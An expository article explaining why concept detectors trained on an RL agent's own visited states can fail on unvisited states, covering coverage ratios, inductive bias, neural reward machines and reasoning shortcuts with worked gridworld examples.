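# Why a concept detector learned from an agent's own experience can fail on states the agent has not visited, and how random actions help

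## How an agent comes to train its own concept detector

A concept detector is a learned function that takes an observation, such as a camera image or a video game frame, and outputs the concepts that are true in it, for example that a door is in view, that the door is open, or that the agent is standing on lava. Researchers build these detectors into agents that learn by trial and error, and in many of these systems the training examples come from the agent's own runs. The detector therefore gets no examples of states the agent never visits, and it can be wrong about those states even when every metric computed from the training data looks fine.

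Concept detectors have no settled name in the literature. Researchers who state tasks in a formal language mostly call them "labelling functions". Others use "symbol grounder" or "concept predictor" for essentially the same thing.

### States, policies and visits

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of its introduction to the field, defines the standard terms. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. The state $s$ is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The observation is what the agent receives of the state, which may be only part of it (papers often write $s$ for both). At each step the agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the situation is. Training aims for a large total reward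 over a whole run. Later rewards are often multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, for each step of delay.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, $a_t = \mu(s_t)$. A stochastic policy draws the action from a distribution that depends on the state, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory of $T$ steps is

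$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to $s_{t+1}$.

This product includes the policy's action probability at every step. If the policy gives an action probability zero in some state, every trajectory that takes that action there also has probability zero, however long the agent runs. A deterministic policy gives probability zero to all actions but one in every state. Reinforcement learning tends to end up near such policies, and OpenAI notes that there is always a deterministic optimal policy. The common softmax policy keeps every action's probability above zero, but Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that its optimum lies where the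 parameters go to infinity, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

How often a policy is in each state is its visit distribution, $d_\pi(s)$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it over a run of $T$ steps. Let $d_\pi^t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ if it has followed $\pi$ up to then. The visit distribution is the average of these:

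$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t(s).$$

For runs without a fixed end, theorists such as Agarwal and colleagues prefer a discounted version. Write $p_t(s)$ for the chance that the agent, following $\pi$ from its starting state, is in $s$ after $t$ steps. Then

$$d_{\pi,\gamma}(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s) + \gamma\, p_1(s) + \gamma^2 p_2(s) + \cdots\right].$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ are larger for earlier steps, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values sum to one over all states. The two versions can weight states quite differently, but both assign zero to a state that the policy never enters.

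### What a detector is for

In the simplest design, the detector is part of the policy. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$, where the detector $g$ turns the state into concepts and a second network $f$ turns the concepts into an action. The raw image can therefore influence the action only through the concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats each concept as a yes-or-no function of the state, $c_i : \mathcal{S} \to \{0,1\}$, such as whether a paddle's position is greater than zero.

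Making a policy act through such a bottleneck restricts it, and the main benefit is readability. Raman and colleagues point out that a person can trace a bad decision to the concept that the detector got wrong, and can override that concept while the agent is running. In DoorKey, a small gridworld with a key and a door, Ye and colleagues changed only the concept for whether the door is open, and the agent's action changed as a result. Detectors also let people state instructions in symbols. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reaching an egg, then a pickaxe, then a door, without stepping on lava. An agent can track its progress through that task only if it can recognise eggs and lava in its observations. Planning needs the same link between symbols and observations. In *SkillWrapper*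 (2025), a robot starts with no symbols and tries out its skills. If two attempts at stacking, for example, look alike in the current vocabulary but only one succeeds, the system prompts a foundation model (a large, general-purpose pretrained model) for a new predicate that tells them apart. The predicates then go into a model for planning.

### Where the labels come from

To train $g$, somebody or something has to supply the right answers for a set of states. A human annotator is the obvious source, and a slow one. The standard recipe needs a concept label for every state the agent passes through in training. An earlier method that Ye and colleagues used for comparison consumed between 1 and 15 million labels per environment. Their own method, LICORICE, reached about the same reward with 300 to 500 labels in three simple environments and 3,000 to 5,000 in two Atari games. It lets the current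 policy run, keeps a random sample of the states visited, picks out those on which several separately trained detectors disagree most, and sends only these to the annotator. The detector trains on the answers, the rest of the policy trains on top of the detector, and the loop starts again. (The "human" in the main experiments was an idealisation: the labels came out of the simulators, and the authors treated them as the work of an annotator who makes no mistakes.)

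A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can label concepts in place of a person. When Ye and colleagues tried GPT-4o, its labels were wrong 13% of the time in a gridworld with moving obstacles, 30% in DoorKey, and more than 80% in the Atari games Boxing and Pong, where a single concept can take hundreds of values. A current model would presumably do much better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but its labels could still be wrong. *CDE* (2025) allows for such errors by using the vision-language model's output only as noisy supervision, so the policy does not act on it directly.

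A simulator stores the true position of every object, so a short function can read the concepts from its variables or, for old Atari games, from the console's memory. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) report in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use hand-designed symbol evaluators of this kind, built on the simulator. Krug and Neider (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that the user has to write a suitable labelling function for each environment and task. A physical robot usually has no such store of true positions to read from.

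The last option is to train the detector from the reward instead of concept labels. If the task is to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door while avoiding lava, and a run ends early with a penalty, then the agent must have stepped on lava. Pannacci and colleagues train their detector only from this kind of evidence. They use a reward machine, a finite automaton that takes the detected concepts as input at each step and outputs the reward, and they train the policy on the same runs.

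An agent trains its own concept detector when its policy determines which states get labeled, whether the labels come from a person, a model, a simulator or the reward. Even a perfect annotator labels only the states provided. In LICORICE and in the system of Pannacci and colleagues, those states come from the learning agent's own policy. Li and colleagues instead collected theirs before any task training began, from random movement in a gridworld and from a person steering a simulated robot.

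### A learner that selects its own examples

In ordinary supervised learning, someone might collect a set of photographs, train a classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed") and that the classifier will be used on data from the same distribution. The i.i.d. assumption is a fair approximation for photographs because the classifier's output for one does not affect which one comes next.

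An agent's actions affect which inputs it receives. Ross and colleagues write that learning to imitate an expert is difficult because the distribution of inputs depends on the policy, which training changes. This distribution, $d_\pi$, usually can't be calculated beforehand, so one has to sample from it by running the policy.

Holding out part of the agent's data as a test set does not solve this problem. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) reject this approach because it measures only how well a model uses data after collection and ignores the effect of exploration, so an agent that performs well on a very small part of its world could pass.

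A policy may cover only a small part of the conceivable concept combinations. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts there are $2^k$ combinations, so twelve concepts allow 4,096. Raman and colleagues note that actual runs concentrate on a small subset, partly because many combinations are physically impossible and partly because the policy keeps returning to the same few. This keeps their optimisation problem manageable, but it can cause trouble for a detector trained on those runs, because possible combinations that are missing from the training data may turn up later when the policy changes.

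The resulting problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the states a model trained on and those it later has to work on. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) show that researchers apply the term to several different mismatches, in trajectories, in visit distributions, or between training and deployment data. They would reserve it for cases where some component of the interaction changes, such as the environment's dynamics or the way it produces observations, which is sensible for sorting out claims about robustness. But they also note that ordinary policy updates can change the visit distribution while the environment stays the same. The broad sense is more useful for detectors, because unfamiliar states cause them the same problem whether the policy or the environment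 has changed.

Witty and colleagues also sort states by how an agent could end up in them, using a threshold $\alpha$ close to zero.

- A state is **on-policy** if the agent, following its own policy $\pi$ from a starting state, encounters it with probability greater than $\alpha$.
- A state is **off-policy** if $\pi$ does not reach it in this sense but at least one other policy does.
- A state is **unreachable** if no policy reaches it in the training environment, although the environment's rules still apply there.

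They illustrate an unreachable state with a gridworld where every move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. The agent can never get to the top left corner from its fixed starting cell. An agent placed in that corner could easily reach the goal, so the corner is a valid state even though training can't produce it. The threshold $\alpha$ matters mostly for stochastic policies, which may reach almost any state with some tiny probability. It sets how unlikely a visit must be for the state to count as unreachable.

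### The corridor

Take an agent on a grid with four actions: up, down, left and right. It starts at the left end of a corridor (S) and earns its reward at the right end (G). One corridor cell holds an apple (A), which is red and round. Another cell (o) opens onto a side passage, and $k$ successive "up" moves from that cell put the agent on a lava tile (L), which is red and square. Every other cell is bare grey floor. The agent observes only the cell it is standing on. With $k = 3$ the map looks like this:

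```
            L
            .
            .
S . . A . . o . . G
```

Training has produced a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. It goes right at every cell and never enters the passage. The ten corridor cells are on-policy, and over a run of ten steps each has $d_\pi = 1/10$. The passage and the lava tile have $d_\pi = 0$. They are off-policy but reachable, because a different policy could move up at the opening and keep going. A state in which the agent stands on a green apple is unreachable, because this environment has no green apples.

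Now suppose the agent needs a detector for the concept "apple" and trains one on these runs with correct labels. Two candidates are "red means apple" and "round means apple". Both output yes on the apple and no on bare floor, so both match the labels on everything the greedy policy observes. They disagree on the lava tile, where "red means apple" outputs yes and "round means apple" outputs no.

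## Why a perfect fit on visited states says little about the others

More runs with the same greedy policy cannot settle the disagreement over the lava tile. Write $e_g(s)$ for the error of detector $g$ in state $s$: 1 if its answer is wrong, 0 if it is right. Training lowers the average error on the collected examples, and as examples accumulate that average approaches

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(g) = \sum_s d_{\text{train}}(s)\, e_g(s),$$

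where $d_{\text{train}}$ is the visit distribution of the policy that collected the data. Each state counts in proportion to its visits. A state with probability zero contributes zero times its error, so a mistake there costs nothing. The same goes for cross-entropy and any other loss that training adds up example by example.

In the corridor, the sum has ten terms of weight 1/10, and "red means apple" and "round means apple" both score 0. A million more runs would only add copies of the same ten cells. If somebody had wanted a detector for red things instead of apples, the labels on these runs would have been identical, so any learning algorithm would have returned the same detector for both purposes. Its answer on the lava tile would be wrong for one of them.

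*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems about all learning algorithms. Take an infinite set of inputs and any three candidate yes-or-no functions. On each input at least two of the three agree, since there are only two possible answers, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If all training examples come from those inputs, the data can't show which of the two functions is the true one. The paper uses this to construct a training distribution, spread over infinitely many inputs, where for every algorithm and every sample size there is a true function on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of exceeding a fixed error level. If the training distribution instead gives every input some positive probability, and the set of candidates is finite, then a finite number of examples is enough to reach any chosen accuracy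 on whatever distribution the detector is later used on.

The negative result is a worst case, because Yang and colleagues choose the training distribution so that it hides the difference. Nobody chooses an agent's states to mislead its detector, but the states missing from its experience aren't random either. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid lava won't provide examples of being in lava.

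### New states from the old distribution

A state can be missing from the data because it is rare, or because its probability is zero. Ordinary statistical guarantees deal with the first case. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives one for state abstractions, functions that group many observations into a few abstract states. In a continuous environment an agent practically never meets the same state twice, so nearly every state is new to it. Abel trains a network $\phi$ on $n$ sampled states so that a policy acting only on the abstract state, $\pi_\phi$, reproduces a near-optimal policy $\pi^*$. The theorem, originally from Asadi and colleagues, is that with probability $1-\delta$

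$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\big\|\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_1\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{2} + 2\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Rad}(\Phi) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2. On the right, $\Delta$ is the training error, and $\mathrm{Rad}(\Phi)$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well networks of this family could fit random labels. The last term shrinks as data accumulate, and is about 0.024 with 10,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$.

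The average runs over $\rho$, the same fixed distribution that produced the training states. Abel calls this a "friendly assumption". If $\rho$ is the greedy policy's visit distribution in the corridor, the lava tile also has weight zero on the left side of the bound, so the bound holds even for an abstraction that groups lava with apples. An abstraction can still work where the guarantee doesn't apply. In Abel's experiments, abstractions trained on some versions of a task sped up learning on other versions, both in a navigation problem called Puddle World and in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task.

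A new distribution can also cause errors when every state in it is familiar. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with three states, where the first leads to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to itself. If the first two are merged into one abstract state, runs that start in the first state spend one step in each of the merged states, so the estimated chance of leaving the abstract state at each step is 50%. Runs that start in the second state would give an estimate of 100%. In general, the learned transition probabilities are averages over the merged states, weighted by how often each was visited. They don't depend on the visits if the abstraction merges only bisimilar states, meaning states with the same expected rewards and the same chances of reaching each abstract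 state.

### The coverage ratio

How much can the error grow when the policy changes? Let $d_{\text{new}}$ be the visit distribution in use. Multiplying and dividing each term by $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ gives

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(g) = \sum_s \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}\, d_{\text{train}}(s)\, e_g(s) \;\le\; C \cdot \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(g), \qquad C = \max_s \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}.$$

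$C$, the coverage ratio, is never below 1, because both distributions sum to one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) states the inequality for errors of any kind and uses it to analyse offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from logged data without further interaction. In that field, $C$ is usually called the "concentrability coefficient".

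Suppose a tile has probability 0.001 in training and 0.2 in use, while all other states become rarer by one common factor. Then $C = 0.2/0.001 = 200$. A detector that is wrong only on this tile has an error of 0.1% in training and 20% in use, which is exactly the bound. A detector with the same training error but with all its mistakes on other states would have an error of about 0.08% in use, so the training error alone does not distinguish the two.

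The bound is a worst case because it treats every mistake as if it sat on the state with the largest ratio. With a training error of 1% it allows an error of 200%, which is no information at all. A second bound is often better when training errors are large. Moving a certain amount of visit probability from one state to another can raise the error by at most that amount, so

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(g) \le \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \left|d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{train}}(s)\right|.$$

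For the tile, this gives 1% + 19.9% = 20.9%. The 19.9% stays however good the detector gets on its training distribution, whereas the ratio bound falls to 0.2% if training error falls to 0.001%. More data from the same policy therefore help when $C$ is large but finite, unlike when it is infinite. If 500 labeled states are drawn independently, the chance that none of them is the tile is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. With 5,000 states, it is below 1%.

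A small change in policy doesn't guarantee a small change in how often the agent visits each state, because the differences can add up over a long run. Abel proves that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most $\kappa$ in total in every state, their discounted visit distributions differ by at most $\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ in total. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, this limit is 0.99, so the second bound allows the error to rise by almost 50 percentage points.

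If the new policy visits a state that has probability zero in training, $C$ is infinite and the first bound no longer guarantees anything, though a detector may still make no mistakes. In the corridor, suppose the new policy goes right to the opening and then up to the lava. It passes through seven corridor cells, two passage cells and the lava tile, each with probability 1/10. The ratio is 1 for the seven corridor cells and infinite for the other three. "Red means apple" now has an error of 10%, because it is wrong on the lava, and "round means apple" still has none. Both detectors are right on the two passage cells, which look exactly like the corridor floor.

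In offline reinforcement learning an infinite ratio can be more serious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the result for a finite list of states with nothing linking one state to another. The number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to $C$, and if $C$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that $C$ depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown, so practitioners use approximations such as estimated density ratios. A detector's designer has much the same problem, since the policy that will use the detector may not exist yet.

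### What decides the answer on an unvisited state

A trained detector's answer on the lava tile comes from the learning method's inductive bias, which is whatever makes the method end up with one function out of the many that fit the data equally well.

A small linear detector shows the effect. Each observation has two features, red and round, each 0 or 1. The detector computes the score $w_1 \cdot \text{red} + w_2 \cdot \text{round}$, which should be 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. Bare floor is $(0,0)$ and scores 0 with any weights. The apple is $(1,1)$, so fitting both states requires only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The unvisited lava tile is $(1,0)$, so its score is $w_1$, which can be any number.

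Gradient descent on the squared error still converges to particular weights. If the weights start at zero, they move only in the direction of the apple's features, so they grow equally and stop at ½ each. The lava tile then scores ½. Suppose the camera renders colour more strongly, so that red counts as 2 instead of 1. The apple becomes $(2,1)$, the weights stop at $(2/5, 1/5)$, and the lava tile, now $(2,0)$, scores 4/5. Colour gets more weight than shape because its value is larger, although both predict the labels equally well.

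Brown and Young (2026) found something similar in deep networks in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The two features always coincided, so an agent earned the same reward whether it learned to go to red things or to crosses. They then put each of 108 agents into mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training constrained these choices, but they were regular enough that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

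These were goals rather than concept detectors, but the agents used convolutional networks, a standard type for images, and a detector of that type would plausibly learn "round means apple" in the corridor. The network's bias would then happen to match the concept. If the agent needed to recognise red objects, the same bias would produce the wrong detector.

Brown and Young also trained 96 of the agents a second time, usually on a different goal. The agents continued to favour features of the first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. If detectors behave the same way, a detector may keep using a feature it learned from an early policy's data even after a later policy has supplied better examples.

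The features that coincide with an object need not belong to it. An agent that always follows the same route meets each thing at the same place and time, so a detector that received the step number could fit the corridor runs perfectly with the rule "the fourth cell means apple". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case in which a video game agent earned its reward by collecting a coin at the end of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

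### When a detector extrapolates correctly

If the detector is restricted to one kind of function, a perfect fit on visited states may carry over to the others. In the earlier linear example, where red and round both equal 1, adding a green apple $(0,1)$ with the label "apple" forces $w_2 = 1$ and therefore $w_1 = 0$. The lava tile then gets its correct score of 0, although it never appears in training and $C$ is still infinite. Jiang and Xie explain such cases with a finer ratio, which compares errors under the two distributions only for functions that the learner could output. For linear functions, this ratio stays finite if the training data cover every direction in feature space that the new states use. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) proposes another measure of coverage that can be finite when $C$ is not.

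This remedy has two limits. First, the agent cannot reach the green apple in the corridor, so no policy can supply that example. Second, the concept must satisfy the restriction. If a round grey stone labeled "not an apple" replaces the green apple, then $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 = 1$, and the detector classifies lava as an apple with full confidence, because "red and round" is not a weighted sum of "red" and "round".

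Recent theory on extrapolation also gives guarantees outside the training distribution only under an assumption. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) describes the problem as ill-posed unless one assumes some relationship between the training data and the new inputs. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), earlier methods typically needed data from the new distribution, new inputs confined to the region that training covered, or a known causal structure. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves how fast the error shrinks for inputs well outside the training region, but only for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine them elsewhere. Its estimators also require rough knowledge of where the new inputs will lie. A yes-or-no concept jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary, so such a theorem doesn't apply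 directly, though it might apply to a smooth confidence score.

For images, the helpful structure is a representation that keeps concepts separate. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise two concepts at once, such as colour and shape, while withholding some combinations. In one experiment each concept had three values, and each value appeared with only one partner. Even with four times as many images, accuracy was 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. This is expected, because the two concepts coincide completely in such data and no number of images can separate them. More worryingly, networks also did badly when each value appeared with two of its three possible partners. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped by around 78% on unseen combinations, although the drop was only 3% for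 the orientation of a shape in another dataset. These results come from the version of each network that did best on the test combinations, so ordinary training would presumably do no better.

Greater variety did help. Once training included more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets, and the networks' internal representations had become nearly additive: the vector for a red square was close to a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. Additivity makes extrapolation easy, because one can then calculate an unseen combination from seen ones:

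$$\text{green square} = \text{green circle} + \text{red square} - \text{red circle}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are exactly additive and the concept vectors are sufficiently independent of each other, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. But their networks acquired this structure only after training on most of the combinations.

Pretraining on large image collections provides part of it in advance. In the same study, the pretrained vision models CLIP and DINOv2 had partly additive representations. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Every pretrained model beat the network trained from scratch, but all still improved with more varied training combinations.

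The evidence from control tasks is more mixed. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) tests pretrained encoders in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside it. An earlier study had found that pretrained encoders made generalisation slightly harder for this kind of agent, but it had tested only mild changes of a type that already varied in training. Jones and colleagues changed things that had been constant in training, such as the texture of a table, or the weather on a simulated motorway from sunshine to fog at night. Under these larger changes, agents with pretrained encoders did much better than agents trained from scratch. Retraining only the last quarter of the encoder's layers gave the highest average performance under the most extreme changes.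 Only three agents were trained per configuration, so small differences between the variants are unreliable.

A pretrained encoder has processed millions of images that the agent's policy would never produce, so fog or an unfamiliar table is less new to it. But the detector's final layer, which turns the encoder's features into "apple" or "not apple", still learns from the agent's runs. In the corridor, the encoder may represent redness and roundness separately, but the final layer learns from one red, round apple and nine cells of grey floor, which don't show whether redness, roundness or both identify an apple.

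## Detectors learned from reward alone

In the corridor, every training example came with a correct label for "apple". A detector learned from reward alone has only the agent's runs and the rewards along the way, with no labels. Several detectors can then fit the same data while giving different answers, even on states the agent has visited many times. Which ones fit depends on where the agent goes and on the task, since a concept that never affects the reward can't be learned from it.

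### Reward machines

Many tasks reward a sequence of events instead of a single state. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses a gridworld with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava tile, which is harmless in this version. The agent must reach the pickaxe, the door and the lava at least once, in any order. Each image shows where the agent is but not where it has been, so the image alone doesn't determine the reward.

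A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It has a finite set of symbols $P$, one per concept, and a finite set of nodes $Q$ with a starting node $q_0$. A labelling function $L$ gives the symbol that is true in each state. Exactly one symbol is true at a time, so the example also needs a symbol for "empty cell". A transition function $\delta_t$ gives the next node, and a reward function $\delta_r$ gives the reward at that node:

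$$q_t = \delta_t\big(q_{t-1}, L(s_t)\big), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(q_t).$$

The machine for this task has eight nodes, one for each combination of items already visited. The policy receives the current node as an extra input. The state and the node together contain everything that future rewards depend on, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods work again.

Suppose the task in the corridor is now to reach the apple without stepping on lava. This task needs only a smaller machine, with three symbols (floor, apple, lava) and three nodes: "start" with reward 0, "success" with reward 1 and "failure" with reward −1. Floor leaves the machine at "start", apple moves it to "success", and lava moves it to "failure". The machine never leaves "success" or "failure" once it gets there.

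### Training a detector through the machine

An ordinary reward machine is useless without $L$. Umili and colleagues give the agent the machine for its task but no labelling function. In a neural reward machine, a neural network $g$ with weights $\theta$ takes the place of $L$. This is the concept detector. Everything in the machine becomes a probability, so that gradient descent can train the detector:

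$$p_t = g(s_t;\theta), \qquad q_t = \sum_{i} p_t[i]\,\big(q_{t-1} M_i\big), \qquad \hat r_t = q_t M_r.$$

1. The detector takes the state $s_t$ and outputs $p_t$, a probability for each symbol.
2. The matrix $M_i$ contains the machine's transitions for symbol $i$. Multiplying the old node probabilities $q_{t-1}$ by $M_i$ gives the new ones if symbol $i$ is true. The sum weights these results by the symbol probabilities.
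3. The matrix $M_r$ lists which reward belongs to which node. It turns the node probabilities into a probability for each possible reward.
4. Training compares $\hat r_t$ with the reward the agent actually received, using the cross-entropy loss. The matrices stay fixed, so only the detector's weights change.

An untrained detector might give each of the three corridor symbols a probability of 1/3 in every state. After one step, the probabilities of "start", "success" and "failure" are then 1/3 each. After two steps they are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, because success and failure are permanent. If the agent stepped on floor and then on the apple, its rewards were 0 and 1, and the machine gave these probabilities of 1/3 and 4/9. Gradient descent raises both probabilities by moving the detector's output towards "floor" for the first state and towards "apple" for the second. The second reward also affects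 the output for the first state, since an apple on the second step only matters if the run hasn't already ended.

Umili and colleagues alternate detector training with reinforcement learning. The agent chooses actions based on the state and the estimated node probabilities, and after every 120 runs they retrain the detector on the recorded states and rewards.

They found that rewards given only at the end of a task work badly. A failed run provides almost no information. A successful run of the three-item task shows that the last state contained one of the three items, but not which one or where the other two were. They therefore used a shaped reward that depends on how far the current node is from the end of the task. This gives the eight nodes four reward values, for three, two, one or no items left. The reward changes whenever the agent reaches a new item, but it still doesn't show which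 item the agent reached.

With the shaped reward, agents performed almost as well as agents that had the true labelling function, and generally much better than agents with a recurrent network as memory. This is good evidence that the method helps with the task, but weaker evidence that the detector is right, because some wrong detectors predict exactly the same rewards.

### Reasoning shortcuts

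A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts to observations that still predicts every observed reward. Umili and colleagues count shortcuts by considering mappings $\alpha: P \to P$ that replace each true symbol with another symbol or with itself. Let $\phi$ be the reward machine without its labelling function, $D$ a set of runs, and $L$ the true labelling function. The count is

$$\#RS(\phi, D, L) = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\bigwedge_{d \in D} (\phi\circ\alpha)\big(L(d)\big) = \phi\big(L(d)\big)\Big\}.$$

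For each run $d$, the right side of the equality is the sequence of rewards that the machine outputs for the true symbols, and the left side is the sequence for the replaced symbols. A mapping adds 1 to the count if the two sequences match on every run in $D$. The correct mapping, which changes nothing, is always counted, so there are shortcuts only if the count exceeds 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1 in its version of the formula, so that zero means no shortcuts.

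Adding trajectories to $D$ adds conditions that a mapping has to meet. This can rule out mappings that passed before, but it can't make a failed mapping pass, so the number of passing mappings never increases.

In the corridor task there are $3^3 = 27$ mappings. How many still fit depends only on which kinds of tile the agent has stepped on:

| Tiles in the data | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| floor | 9 |
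| floor, apple | 3 |
| floor, lava | 3 |
| floor, apple, lava | 1 |

If the first runs end before the agent reaches the apple or the lava, all rewards are 0. The detector must then label floor as floor, but it can give apple and lava any of the three labels. One of these nine mappings swaps apple and lava. The rewards don't rule it out until the agent steps on one of them, because it predicts −1 instead of 1 on the apple and 1 instead of −1 on the lava. Suppose the agent finds the apple first and its policy settles on going there every time. This rules out the swap, but lava can still be labeled lava, floor or apple. Labeling it apple gives the detector "red means apple". A single step onto the lava rules out the two wrong labels.

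Marconato and colleagues give a similar example with images of handwritten digits, where the system receives only the sum of each pair. The examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allow 60 ways to assign values from 0 to 9 to the four digits, and only one is correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out the other 59.

The formula is somewhat too optimistic, because it considers only detectors that treat all observations of a symbol alike. A neural network could recognise lava in the middle of the grid but miss it next to a wall. If the agent has only stepped on lava in the middle, the count may be 1 while the detector is still wrong elsewhere. The theory of Marconato and colleagues has the same limit. They consider detectors whose outputs go through fixed rules to produce a label. They prove that if no shortcuts remain, and the data and rules meet some conditions, a perfect fit to the labels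 implies correct concepts. But the guarantee covers only inputs that the training distribution produces, and strictly only almost all of those.

### Shortcuts that no data removes

Some shortcuts would remain even if the agent tried every possible sequence of symbols. If the task is to visit the pickaxe and the door in any order, a detector that swaps the two still predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts "unremovable" because they depend only on the task.

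They counted them for eight tasks with five symbols, which allow $5^5 = 3{,}125$ mappings. With the symbols written as letters from a to e, the counts, including the correct mapping, were:

| Task | Mappings that always fit |
|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 54 |
| Visit a, b and c | 24 |
| Visit a, then b | 27 |
| Visit a, then b; also visit c | 4 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c | 8 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c and d | 8 |
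| Visit a, then b; avoid c | 4 |
| Visit a, then b; avoid c and d | 4 |

The average is 27.3 for the four tasks without anything to avoid and 6 for the four with something to avoid.

One can work out most of these numbers by hand. For "visit a and b", the two targets can keep their names or swap them, which gives 2 possibilities. The other three symbols never affect the reward, so each can take any of their three names, which gives $3^3 = 27$ possibilities and a total of $2 \times 27 = 54$. If the task fixes the order of the visits, the targets can't swap names, which leaves 27. If c is also forbidden, it affects the reward in its own way, so only two symbols have no effect and the count falls to $2^2 = 4$.

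Umili and colleagues consider these numbers low, and they are low as a share of 3,125. But a small number of shortcuts doesn't mean that training rarely ends in one. A detector that swaps a and b fits the first task exactly as well as the correct detector, so the reward doesn't favour either. Umili and colleagues also have an algorithm that finds a task's shortcuts roughly a thousand times faster than checking every mapping by brute force, so a designer could run it before training.

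Such a mistake doesn't reduce reward on the original task, but it can cause failures when the detector is reused for another task. In "visit the pickaxe and the door", a detector may confuse lava with an empty cell without losing any reward, but it would be a bad starting point for a task where lava is deadly. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that learns its concepts from the rule that it must stop for pedestrians and red lights. It may mistake one for the other and still stop every time. If engineers put the same detector into an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

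### Learning the machine as well

In the work described so far, the machine was correct and fixed. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also learn the matrices $M_i$ and $M_r$ from the agent's runs. Their system starts with the correct number of symbols, five, and either 5 or 30 nodes. The number of nodes made little difference to the results. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks. The gap was largest on tasks with something to avoid, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate penalty for a violation. These results are all training rewards, so they don't show whether the learned symbols match real concepts.

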